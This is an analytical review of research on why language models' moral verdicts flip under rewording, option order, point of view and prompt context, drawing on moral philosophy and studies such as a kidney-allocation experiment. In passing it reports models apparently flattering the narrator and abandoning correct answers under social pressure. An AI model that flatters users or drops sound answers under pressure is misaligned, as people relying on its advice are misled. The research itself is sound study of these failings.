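The answer format can distort a measured verdict, because "yes" is a verdict, a word and usually the first option listed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* varied these three independently to separate their effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking off, had an apparent bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nearly all of it came from tendencies to choose the word "no" and to choose whichever option was listed last. The study also asked models to state a decision in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Classifiers from two developers agreed on 99.3% of them.

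Free-form answers are not necessarily better. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave models the post alone, without instructions, which changed 55% of verdicts. The share blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and 21% of replies to unedited posts contained no verdict. The model that sorted the replies into five verdicts matched each human checker only about half the time, so some of the 55% is sorting error. The crucial difference is probably that one study asked for a decision and the other did not. According to *GYROval* (2026), studies of cultural values disagree even about whether forced choice exaggerates or understates a model's leanings.

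A model's verdict on an action can change with the number of options it is given. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 dilemmas with the help of GPT-4o, each with six possible actions, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory. They offered the actions singly, in pairs, in threes and all together, which can also reveal circular preferences. GPT-4o accepted the sanctity action 83% of the time when it was offered alone and chose it 7% of the time when all six were offered.

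This is not a contradiction, because a model can find all six actions acceptable and still prefer one of them. Llama 3 70B's answers are harder to reconcile. It accepted the care action more often than the authority action when each was presented alone (93% against 70%), but chose the authority action more often when given all six (37% against 31%). These answers could still be coherent if the authority action is the best choice in some dilemmas and unacceptable in others. Researchers would have to compare the answers dilemma by dilemma to find out.

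Too few reruns can hide inconsistency. If a model gives a minority verdict one time in ten, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and the case will look stable. Fifteen runs will all agree only 21% of the time. Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, also matters. At zero, a model that leans 51 to 49 gives the same verdict almost every time. The noise floor then nearly vanishes, but a small change in wording can reverse the verdict in every run. This may be why Elkins and Chun's index rose when they set the temperature to zero.

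Some of the edits that flipped most models' verdicts in the Reddit study look far from trivial. One "surface" edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a dispute about body image. Two reviewers found the core conflict intact in all 100 edits they checked, but one found unintended changes in 19 edits and the other in 8. They flagged the same edits no more often than chance would predict.

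In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), two experts checked the details a model had added to each case, and after 30 cases they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. The paper also warns that edits too weak to affect anything will make any model look robust.

A model can also have a low flip rate because it does not respond to changes that matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes tiny edits that altered the moral content. In one, a person who always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves" became one who pays them off before "buying food for their children". People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.70 to 3.81. Any test of stability therefore needs some edits that ought to change the verdict. More stable verdicts are also not necessarily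 better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model to flip half as often when the options changed places, but its moral judgment did not improve.

### Is "I" the same story as "the main person"?

The largest effect in the Reddit study depends on assuming that first-person and third-person accounts carry the same moral information. On an impartial view they should, because an act is right or wrong regardless of who reports it.

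But a judge knows the facts only through the report, and a sensible listener might trust a neutral narrator, who seems to vouch for the facts, more than someone describing their own quarrel, who has an interest in the outcome and chooses what to mention. If models reasoned this way, retelling a post neutrally should usually help the main person, because the listener would have less reason to suspect a slanted story. Instead, 1,852 verdicts flipped towards blaming the main person and 1,254 towards clearing them. That fits flattery better, since a model that flatters its user would favour the main person less in a story about strangers. However, the figures combine both kinds of retelling, so they are only a hint.

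The rewriting was also not fully neutral. In one example, it changed "my ex" to "their partner" and removed the partner's sex. More importantly, the first-person version kept the narrator as "I" and still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The first-person version changed the Reddit vocabulary and the labels the model had to choose from. Most of the "point-of-view" effect may therefore come from these changes rather than from the point of view.

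The model may be using the slang to identify the forum, then leaning towards that forum's usual verdict, which is that the narrator is not at fault. This would be close to the mechanism behind inherited fragmentation, in which a model's verdict depends on which body of text the wording is associated with. But here that text would come from an internet forum, and the result can be explained without a moral tradition.

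Other experiments change the role the model plays. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had models imagine being one of the people in a dilemma. GPT-4o's average moral score was 2.72 in the third person, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. *ABHBench* (2026) casts the model as an android that may have to shoot someone. Rewriting the prompts in the third person, with the events and dialogue unchanged, altered how often models chose to shoot.

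These shifts need not be errors either. Many people believe their role gives them duties that a bystander doesn't have, or would refuse to do something themselves that they would not condemn in someone else. A researcher who counts every such shift as a flip takes a side in moral philosophy, as in the case where the hostages became family.

A fairer test of the Reddit posts would change only the pronouns, keeping the verdict labels and the details the same. Both versions would tell the model who is speaking and that the facts have been confirmed. If the verdict still flipped at a rate above the noise floor, neither the narrator's credibility nor a change in labels could explain the excess.

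## Telling a contradiction from a clash of premises

Even when a flip persists after controlling for noise and wording, the model may not have contradicted itself. Two statements are logically inconsistent if they cannot both be true, as with P and not-P. A claim is also inconsistent if it implies both Q and not-Q.

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal medical need. Ben has waited longer, and Ana has two young children. In one conversation a model recommends Ben, because patients have a right to treatment in their turn. In another it recommends Ana, because her children would benefit too and the transplant would do more good overall. Without their reasons, the verdicts are:

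- The hospital ought to give the kidney to Ana.
- The hospital ought not to give the kidney to Ana.

With the reasons included, they become:

- In view of total welfare, the hospital ought to give the kidney to Ana.
- In view of Ben's right to his turn, the hospital ought not to give the kidney to Ana.

The unqualified verdicts conflict, but the qualified ones can both be true, just as a job can be attractive for its pay and unattractive for its hours. If no shared standard ranks welfare against the right, the premises are incommensurable in MacIntyre's sense.

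Even the flat verdicts contradict each other only with the help of two further principles. If O(A) means "A ought to happen", the first principle is that O(A) and O(B) together imply O(A and B). The second is that "ought" implies "can". Given O(A) and O(not-A), the first principle implies a duty to bring about both A and not-A, and the second implies that this is possible, which it is not. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the first principle, so that a person can have two real duties and be unable to fulfil both. Kantians keep both principles and conclude that one of the duties was only apparent.

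### Why the contradiction can return

The hospital still has to give the kidney to someone. If a user asks who should get it, all things considered, the model can no longer qualify its answer with "in view of". If it says "Ana" in one conversation and "Ben" in another, on the same facts, it has implied both that welfare outweighs the right in this case and that it does not. Naming the premises removed the earlier contradiction, but it doesn't remove this one, which is about their relative weight.

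The model can avoid contradicting itself if the case is what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a hard choice. As Queloz explains her view, two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. If Ana's and Ben's claims are on a par, the hospital may choose either patient. A model could then recommend Ana today and Ben tomorrow without saying anything false, as long as it does not claim each time that the hospital *must* choose that patient. Researchers who record only which patient the model chose will miss whether it made that claim.

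What the model says about the patient who loses also matters. Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes outweighing a reason from cancelling it. If welfare outweighs Ben's right, Ben still has a claim, and the hospital might owe him an explanation or the next suitable kidney. If Ben has already received a kidney elsewhere, his claim is cancelled and the hospital owes him nothing. Queloz, following Williams, holds that an outweighed value survives as regret, which can lead people to apologise or make amends. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

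A researcher can use Kahn's distinction without deciding whether a model can feel regret, by asking the model what the hospital now owes Ben. If the model's answer in one conversation defended Ben's right and its answer in another is that he is owed nothing, the second answer disregards the right rather than weighing it against welfare.

Training data that records only verdicts has a similar problem. The developers of Delphi, an early model trained to judge everyday actions, welcomed diverse moral judgments in its training set. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that this implies an ideal moral model should contradict itself. The objection succeeds if the data contains only verdicts, but it is much weaker if the data also records the value behind each one, because "wrong, in view of honesty" and "right, in view of kindness" can be consistent with each other.

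### Why a clash of values need not be a mistake

Queloz's argument begins with a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that true statements about the world connect in a web, while lies are "kind of disconnected". If so, a model could in principle use some truths to correct factual errors in its training text or to complete other truths.

Queloz explains this with two properties of factual truths. They are consistent, since no truth contradicts another, and coherent, meaning that they support one another. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so a model that had read only the first fact could work out the second. Coherence also exposes errors. Several witnesses may tell a detective the same careful lie, but sooner or later it will conflict with something the detective has established independently. When two factual beliefs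 conflict, at least one must be wrong, and a sensible person trusts both less until they find the mistake.

The argument then turns to values, where Queloz relies on four claims from the pluralist tradition of Williams and Isaiah Berlin.

1. There are several basic values, and they are not versions of a single master value such as utility.
2. Some of these values are incompatible by nature, so that people can realise one fully only at the expense of another.
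3. Some are incommensurable, with no common currency for trading them and no general rule that puts one first.
4. Truths about value therefore need not fit together into one system.

If these claims are right, a conflict between two moral beliefs need not be evidence of error. "In view of loyalty I ought to keep quiet" and "in view of honesty I ought to speak" may both be true. A model then cannot correct its moral training text by looking for conflicts, as it might correct text about geography. Queloz warns that filtering moral data for consistency could even make the model less accurate by deleting real conflicts.

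Berlin and Williams support the claim of incompatibility in different ways. Berlin bases it on the nature of the values themselves. "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together," Berlin writes in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, and calls this a conceptual truth. An earlier passage, which The Open University reproduces, names justice and generosity, and public and private loyalties, as values that can conflict violently. Williams starts from people's motives. According to *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, he thought that every reason for action depends on some desire, project or commitment. Since a person's motives can conflict, the same person can have reasons for two incompatible acts, and no theory can remove either reason. Someone who thinks that moral duties bind people whatever they want will reject Williams's argument but could still accept Berlin's.

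None of this makes moral choice arbitrary. Queloz stresses that people can have good reasons to put one value ahead of another in a particular situation, even without a scale for measuring both. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes making such choices through John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit.

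Queloz's argument still leaves room for self-correction, because pluralists can insist on treating like cases alike. If Ben's place in the queue counts against giving the kidney to Ana, then Ana's place should count against giving it to Ben when she has waited longer. A model that gives weight to queue position only when a man is at the front has made a mistake that a clash of values doesn't explain. Queloz claims only that truths about value are "at least partly" unsystematic, which is compatible with requiring this kind of consistency.

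The argument also does not show that any particular flip in a model's judgment reflects a real clash of premises. Queloz quotes Williams's remark that beliefs which change too often for internal reasons are more like "propositional moods". If a model switches premises when an irrelevant detail of the story changes, such as the weather, its premises are like moods in this sense, even if both are respectable.

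The published debate about Queloz's paper concerns what kind of adviser an AI system should be. Queloz argues that the more values conflict, the more a decision depends on what matters most to the person making it, and that nobody else can make that judgment for them. Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues that the personal nature of such decisions counts against advisers trained on the user's own values and in favour of generalist ones. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, develops this idea but concludes that conflicts of value limit generalist advisers too.

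An adviser can set out the cases for Ana and Ben and leave the decision to the hospital, so it never has to contradict itself about how much weight each case deserves. An AI system that runs the waiting list can't do this, because it has to allocate the kidney.

### Permanent conflict or a historical accident?

MacIntyre agrees with the pluralists that people now argue from premises they cannot rank, but disagrees about the cause. Berlin thinks the values themselves conflict and will do so as long as people hold them, while MacIntyre attributes much of the conflict to the break-up of older traditions. In later books, MacIntyre argues that one tradition can prove rationally superior to another if its followers can solve problems that the other's followers recognise but cannot solve, and can explain why the other tradition failed. Conflicts that now look permanent might therefore end.

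The contrast is only partial. Drawing on Sophocles's tragedies, *After Virtue* accepts that two duties can both have real authority over someone who cannot fulfil both.

Queloz cites MacIntyre in support of pluralism. Accidents of history mixed together values from very different traditions, and Queloz thinks it would be surprising if the result were a tidy system. That is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that morality must be systematic. But it does not show that the conflict is permanent, since a different course of history might resolve it. Only an argument like Berlin's, about the nature of the values themselves, would rule that out.

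### A procedure for sorting real cases

A researcher who wants to know whether two conflicting verdicts rest on different premises can proceed as follows.

1. Ask the model for its verdict and for the consideration that decided it, many times and in each wording.
2. Turn each stated premise into a rule and write down what it implies for new cases. Choose cases in which the rival premise implies the opposite.
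3. Present the new cases in the style of wording that originally produced the premise, but without mentioning the premise, and count how many verdicts the rule predicts.
4. Check whether the flips gather on one disputed consideration, allowing for how often that consideration appears in the cases.
5. Ask repeatedly for a single recommendation, all things considered, with the facts unchanged.

To test the model's reasoning about Ana and Ben, the researcher could remove the children and say that Ana would gain fifteen years of life from the kidney and Ben five. The right to be treated in turn still favours Ben, and total welfare still favours Ana. If the model cited welfare before but now picks Ben, it was probably responding to the children and not to welfare in general. If a premise predicts at least 17 of 20 such verdicts, luck is an unlikely explanation, because coin flips would match it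 that well only about once in 800 attempts.

If the model's verdict follows the right in one wording and welfare in the other, that suggests a clash of premises, with the wording determining which premise the model applies. If neither premise predicts the verdicts, the model's stated reasons did not determine them, and the flip is ordinary inconsistency. Repeating the request for one recommendation shows whether the model also contradicts itself about which premise should take priority.

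This procedure requires scoring reasons as well as verdicts, which few evaluations do properly. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. About three quarters compared verdicts with a reference answer, although reasonable people disagree about many of the questions. While 48% asked models to justify their verdicts and 39% rated the quality of the reasoning, none tested whether the verdicts were based on those justifications.

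Snoswell and colleagues propose judging a model by whether it is reasonable, as people judge one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar situations alike, and makes understandable mistakes. They argue that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same consideration as equally binding in similar situations. Other people can then predict what the agent will do and cooperate with it. Testing a premise on new cases checks whether the model treats it as equally binding there.

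Almost all the papers that rated reasoning relied on human judges, who may reward prose that merely sounds thoughtful. A model's reasons may also conflict with its verdict, as in some of the answers Elkins and Chun collected. A high score for reasoning therefore means little until someone has checked that the reasons predict the verdicts.

### Who gets the kidney?

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) provide real data for part of this procedure in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. They gave nine models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients could differ in age, how much they drank before diagnosis, and how many family members depended on them. Nine of the choices varied only one of these attributes, and the other five involved trade-offs. Each model answered the whole series 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

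With the prompt fixed, the models answered very consistently. Only 0.2% to 6% of a model's answers differed from its own more common choice, whereas 17% of people's answers differed from the human majority's choice. These figures don't measure how often the models agreed with people.

Dickerson and colleagues then changed the prompt without changing the information about the patients. They removed the earlier answers, shuffled the order of the questions, or described Patient B before Patient A. On average, about 13% of a model's preferences reversed. Apart from two reversals by Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of these occurred in choices between patients with different numbers of dependents. Seven of the 14 choices were of this kind, so if reversals were equally likely in every choice, about half would have occurred in the other seven.

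People disagree morally about whether a patient's dependents should count. Counting them increases total welfare, but ignoring them treats patients as equals whatever their family circumstances. The models also disagreed when patients differed only in their number of dependents. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer.

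A clash of premises would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that one occurred. Question order and chat history do not evoke rights or welfare. A disputed consideration may leave the model nearly indifferent between the options, so that any small change to the prompt changes its answer. The models gave choices without reasons, so nobody can check whether they switched premises.

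A labelling error seems to explain an apparent counterexample in the study's temperature test. The majority choice also changed in a case where the patients differed only in drinking. GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in every run at temperature 1 and the heavier drinker in every run at 0 and 2. Its choice in a case about dependents reversed at the same settings, and swapping the two cases' results would remove both reversals. The same swap works for both DeepSeek models and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

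### Can extra premises excuse anything?

A critic can object that this way of sorting flips is too generous, because someone can always invent another premise that reconciles two verdicts. Queloz makes a similar point about consistency in general. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their model consistent with observation by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the planets' main circles.

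Researchers can tell a contradiction from a clash of premises by limiting the premises in advance and testing them on new cases. If every case could have its own premise, any pattern of choices would fit, so a fit would not be evidence of consistency. GPT-4o's usual choices in the 14 kidney cases all fit the rule of preferring the younger patient, then the one with more dependents, then the lighter drinker. There are only 48 rules of this type, from six orders of the three attributes and two directions for each attribute. Fourteen two-way choices can form 16,384 patterns, so random answers would fit one of the rules at most 0.3% of the time.

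The rule fails on new cases. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues compared patients who were aged 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. GPT-4o now put drinking ahead of age. One could reasonably defend this change by arguing that five drinks a day matter much more than the two a day in the earlier cases. But when the researchers removed the earlier questions and answers from the conversation, GPT-4o put age strictly ahead of drinking for the same patients. Nothing about the patients had changed, so no premise about them can justify both rankings.

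The premise must also be a moral reason, not just a predictor of the verdicts. Without the chat history, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was labelled Patient A when a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health competed for a kidney. "Choose Patient A" predicts all of those verdicts, but a patient's label is not a moral reason to give them a kidney.

Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy would object to the demand for prediction. They hold that a feature can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it in another, so a premise that fails on a new case may still have been a good reason in the old one. This is a fair defence when the cases differ, but it cannot excuse opposite final verdicts on identical facts unless the model presents both choices as permissible.

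## Comparing moral questions with non-moral ones and models with people

The kidney cases all involved moral questions, so they cannot show whether the same models would have answered non-moral questions more consistently. To find out, researchers need to make the same edits to a control set of non-moral questions.

### What the control questions must match

The control questions should resemble the moral ones in length, format, difficulty and how much people disagree about them. An edit can disturb more in a long story than in a one-line question, and a yes-or-no format introduces biases that other formats may not. A researcher can match difficulty by running each unedited question many times and pairing moral and non-moral questions whose answers have similar normalized entropy.

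Moral and non-moral questions also need to be matched separately on how much people disagree about them. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared controversial topics, such as euthanasia, with uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. Chat models were much more consistent on the uncontroversial topics. Across questions about the same topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on these, though GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. A researcher who compared euthanasia with arithmetic could easily mistake an effect of controversy for an effect of morality. Some researchers use comparisons of cities or isotopes as factual controls, and these have the same weakness because few people argue about them.

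The best design has two kinds of control questions. The first is disputed factual questions, such as which cause did most to bring about a war. The second is disputed non-moral evaluations, such as whether a novel's ending works or whether a family would be wise to buy a house now. If a model often reverses its answers on evaluations of every kind but seldom on facts, the problem is with evaluation in general.

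MacIntyre thinks fragmentation causes much of people's moral disagreement, so choosing equally disputed non-moral questions as controls may hide part of the effect that the researcher is looking for. Reporting the results with and without this matching would show how much it changes them.

A poor control can also make an effect look specific to morality when it is not. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched for the internal components that produce moral verdicts. Their moral prompts ended in "is morally", while their original controls described things like the weather and ended in phrases like "is typically". In Llama-3.2-1B, interfering with a component affected the moral prompts 2.25 times as much as these controls, on average. When the researchers switched to controls about manners, prudence and other non-moral norms,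 with the same ending and possible answers, the ratio fell to 1.03.

### What a 20% flip rate means

Suppose, using invented figures, that rewording changes a model's verdicts on 20% of 500 moral dilemmas and its answers to 19% of 500 matched non-moral questions. The gap is 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. A general sensitivity to wording could then account for nearly all the changes in moral verdicts.

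If the control rate is 5%, the gap is 15 points, give or take 4, so about three quarters of the moral flips need another explanation. Possible explanations include inherited fragmentation and real conflict within morality.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, used a similar design but applied social pressure instead of rewording the questions. They gave nine models factual and moral questions with two options each, then asked again, adding a claim that experts or most people favoured one option. Under the strongest pressure towards the wrong answer, the models changed a correct answer on 31.8% of factual questions and 37.1% of moral ones.

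The gap between moral and factual rates varied widely across models. Kim and Flanigan's figures show a lower moral rate in two of the nine, although they write that it was higher in all of them. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave way on 67.9% of factual questions and 11.5% of moral ones. Excluding it raises the average gap from 5 percentage points to 13.

The two sets of questions also differed in difficulty. The models initially got 69% of the factual questions right but only 50% of the moral ones, which is no better than guessing. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a collection of scenarios with moral labels. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% on them is suspiciously low. Liga and colleagues tested models with only 1 to 14 billion parameters on short scenarios from the same collection, and those models typically rated an acceptable scenario above an unacceptable one about nine times in ten.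 GPT-4o's low score may therefore be due to the labels or the question format rather than its grasp of morality.

Kim and Flanigan's main conclusion depends on those labels. On factual questions, the models followed pressure towards the right answer more often than pressure towards the wrong one (40.2% against 31.8%). On moral questions, the two rates were almost equal (36.8% and 37.1%), and Kim and Flanigan infer that models can't tell good moral advice from bad. But if the labels are unrelated to a model's answers, the answers labelled "right" and those labelled "wrong" are both random samples of its answers, and it will abandon both equally often however good its judgment is.

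The better evidence that moral questions differ from factual ones comes from answers the model gave with a probability above 90%. Misleading pressure overturned 41.2% of these answers on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. A model can still be confident for a bad reason, such as a tendency to pick the letter A.

### Contradictions about contracts and hotel rooms

Models also contradict themselves on non-moral questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts, for instance whether a contract clause was valid. One version of each question began "Do you agree" and another "Do you disagree". Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

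Braun's counts suggest a bias toward "yes" in four of the five models, the opposite of Braun's conclusion. A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so half its answers would be "yes". For those four models the share was between 60% and 65%, which means they must have said "yes" to both questions in at least 20% to 30% of the pairs. GPT-4o's share was 49%. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model had chosen the negative option in a neutral format, but a consistent model would answer "no" to that question when it had chosen the positive option.

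In a more demanding test, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They then asked the models for the most the person would pay for one item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person had no preference between it and another.

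The answers should fit together. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $500 for a direct flight and $400 for a flight with one stop, and the tickets cost $450 and $300. The traveller gains $50 from the direct flight and $100 from the other, so the price of the flight with a stop could rise by $50 before the two were equally attractive. In general, the price change should equal

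(value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A).

If the model says $10 when asked directly, its two estimates cannot come from the same set of values.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so that chance variation would largely cancel out. They looked for the dollar values of the items that best reproduced those averages. An item could have any value, so the test allowed for any way of weighing comfort against convenience, but it assumed that a dollar matters equally at every price.

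None of the six models passed. For five of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of values could reproduce the answers in any of the nine groups of questions. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four groups. Even with the best possible values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question favoured opposite purchases by more than chance would explain.

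These reversals are the closest measure in the data to a flip rate, but Ford and colleagues asked no moral questions, so researchers can't subtract the figure from a moral flip rate. If no single scale of value fits models' moral choices, that alone doesn't show that rival moral traditions are the cause, because the same models' judgments about hotel rooms fail a similar test.

### Do models have separate machinery for moral judgment?

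If models stored moral fragments separately, some internal components might serve only moral judgment. Liga and colleagues looked for such components in 14 openly available models. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a word or so, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involved prudence, taste, the use of evidence or manners, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing each one's intended category, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

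The researchers focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed. They had already identified the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral verdicts.

Those heads affected judgments about every kind of norm. They accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for the other norms when the prompt ended in "is morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and a slightly smaller share for moral pairs when it ended in "is" (0.90). When the prompt included "morally", disabling the ten heads weakened the preference for the better phrase by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the others. Without that word, the heads mattered just as much when something good or bad simply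 happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

The models could still tell the standards apart. When they were prompted to say what each phrase was "a matter of", their answers matched the annotators' 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing an internal direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all. So the models contain something specifically moral, but it has a small effect on their verdicts.

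These results are evidence against a self-contained moral module. They also suggest using judgments about manners and prudence as controls, because those judgments should flip too if a fault in the shared heads causes moral flips.

Inherited fragmentation does not require a separate module, however. A model could use the same heads to turn rival moral considerations into verdicts. The hypothesis requires only that the model associate different wordings with conflicting conclusions, and these associations could be stored anywhere in the network. Liga and colleagues' pairs could not reveal such conflicts because they use cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as mocking a crying child. A direct test would vary the vocabulary used to describe disputed cases, such as abortion, and check whether this alters the information that reaches the shared heads.

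### How consistent are people?

People do not always repeat their own moral judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Each dilemma asked whether to sacrifice one person to save five. On average, 14% of judgments switched between "should" and "should not", with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Most of these changes do not seem to come from reconsidering the dilemmas. People who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about them accounted for only about a fifth of the changed judgments, and those who had changed once were more likely to change again.

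Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a noise floor of 4% to 13% for models, which looks similar, but a model starts fresh on every run, while a person has a week of experiences between answers.

Models do worse than people when questions are edited in some ways. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing over acting. This need not be inconsistent, because many moral philosophers defend a real difference between doing harm and allowing it. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which is harder to defend because their advice could change when the question was reworded to ask the opposite. The human participants showed no such tendency, either in the standard dilemmas or in everyday ones adapted from Reddit.

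Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning. Their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, concludes that the biases likely arise from this fine-tuning. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases. The pre-trained version had neither, and neither did Centaur, a relative of Llama fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

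If that is right, the yes–no bias did not come from fragmented moral language in the training text, because the pre-trained model learned from the same text and did not have the bias. The evidence comes from one family of models, so it is only suggestive.

A simple yes-or-no check may miss a related bias in newer models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, showed almost no overall bias towards yes or no. But when the options were labelled A and B and their order was balanced, the model still tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, saying it approved when asked whether it approved and that it opposed when asked whether it opposed. This tendency measured 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. All 20 test cases were moral dilemmas, so they don't show whether the model would do the same with contract clauses.

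On other edits, people do no better than models and sometimes worse. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* found that models answered paraphrased questions at least as consistently as its 81 human participants. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 philosophers and 921 other academics and found that moral philosophers don't offer a higher standard of consistency.

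One of their scenarios describes a disease that will kill 800 people. Respondents choose between a programme that will save 200 of them for certain and one that has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers gambled when the options described how many would be saved, and 79% when they described how many would die. At least 47% of philosophers would therefore have chosen differently under the other wording, compared with at least 40% of the other academics.

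The order in which people read the cases also affected their judgments. In one pair of cases, a person saves five people from a runaway boxcar, either by diverting it onto someone else or by pushing someone in front of it. When participants read about diverting first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when they read about pushing first. Philosophers were no less susceptible to order than anyone else, even when they specialised in ethics or when the researchers made them pause to reflect.

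The 47% should not be compared with a model's average flip rate, because the researchers chose a scenario already famous for producing a large effect and showed the two wordings to different people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that showing the wordings to different people cannot accurately measure the extent of framing effects, and that researchers should also show both wordings to the same person.

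### The same culture shaped both

If a model and a group of people flip equally often on the same moral questions, the result fits two explanations. A defender of inherited fragmentation can say that both learned their moral language from the same culture and so inherited its disorder. A sceptic can say that people flip because their attention and memory are limited, and that the model either picked up the resulting habits from their writing or has limits of its own.

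Giving people the matched non-moral questions would help explain their inconsistency. If they change their answers just as often on those, ordinary cognitive limits are a sufficient explanation. Landy, Lemli and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *Moral preference reversals*, where they found that people's ranking of two acts can reverse when the researcher asks in a different way, much as consumers' preferences between products do.

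If people changed their answers more often on moral questions than on non-moral ones, both explanations would remain possible. Someone who is wrong about a moral dilemma may never find out, whereas a forecaster who is wrong about rain learns of the mistake the next day. People's ordinary limits could therefore make them less consistent on moral questions even without any conflict between moral traditions.

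The philosophers' views about principles also suggest that reading the cases in a different order did not make them switch traditions. Many Thomists distinguish pushing from diverting by the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than harm that is a side effect. A switch should have changed philosophers' support for the doctrine along with their verdicts, but support barely differed, at 59% in one order and 62% in the other. This evidence is weak, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, from 2012, found a shift from 62% to 46%.

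A sharper test would compare people who learned their morals within a single working tradition with otherwise similar people who did not. MacIntyre's thesis suggests that rewording would sway the first group less than the second on moral questions, but not on other subjects. Members of a close religious community might fit the first group, but they might also resist rewording because they hold firmer moral opinions, which are hard to change whatever their source.

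## Testing for several consistent outlooks inside one model

A model that switched between two consistent outlooks would look inconsistent to anyone who only counted its verdicts. Inherited fragmentation predicts several such outlooks, while generic non-robustness predicts at most one ranking, blurred by chance and wording. Researchers can sometimes tell the two explanations apart by checking how a model's choices between pairs of options fit together.

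### What one noisy ranking cannot produce

The usual statistical model of repeated choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each option a score, and the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

Developers use this same formula, written differently, for preference models. The scores put the options in one ranking, and choices between options with similar scores are close to a coin toss.

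If every option has one score and chance disturbs each choice independently, the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. This is because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and a wider gap can't make A's win less likely.

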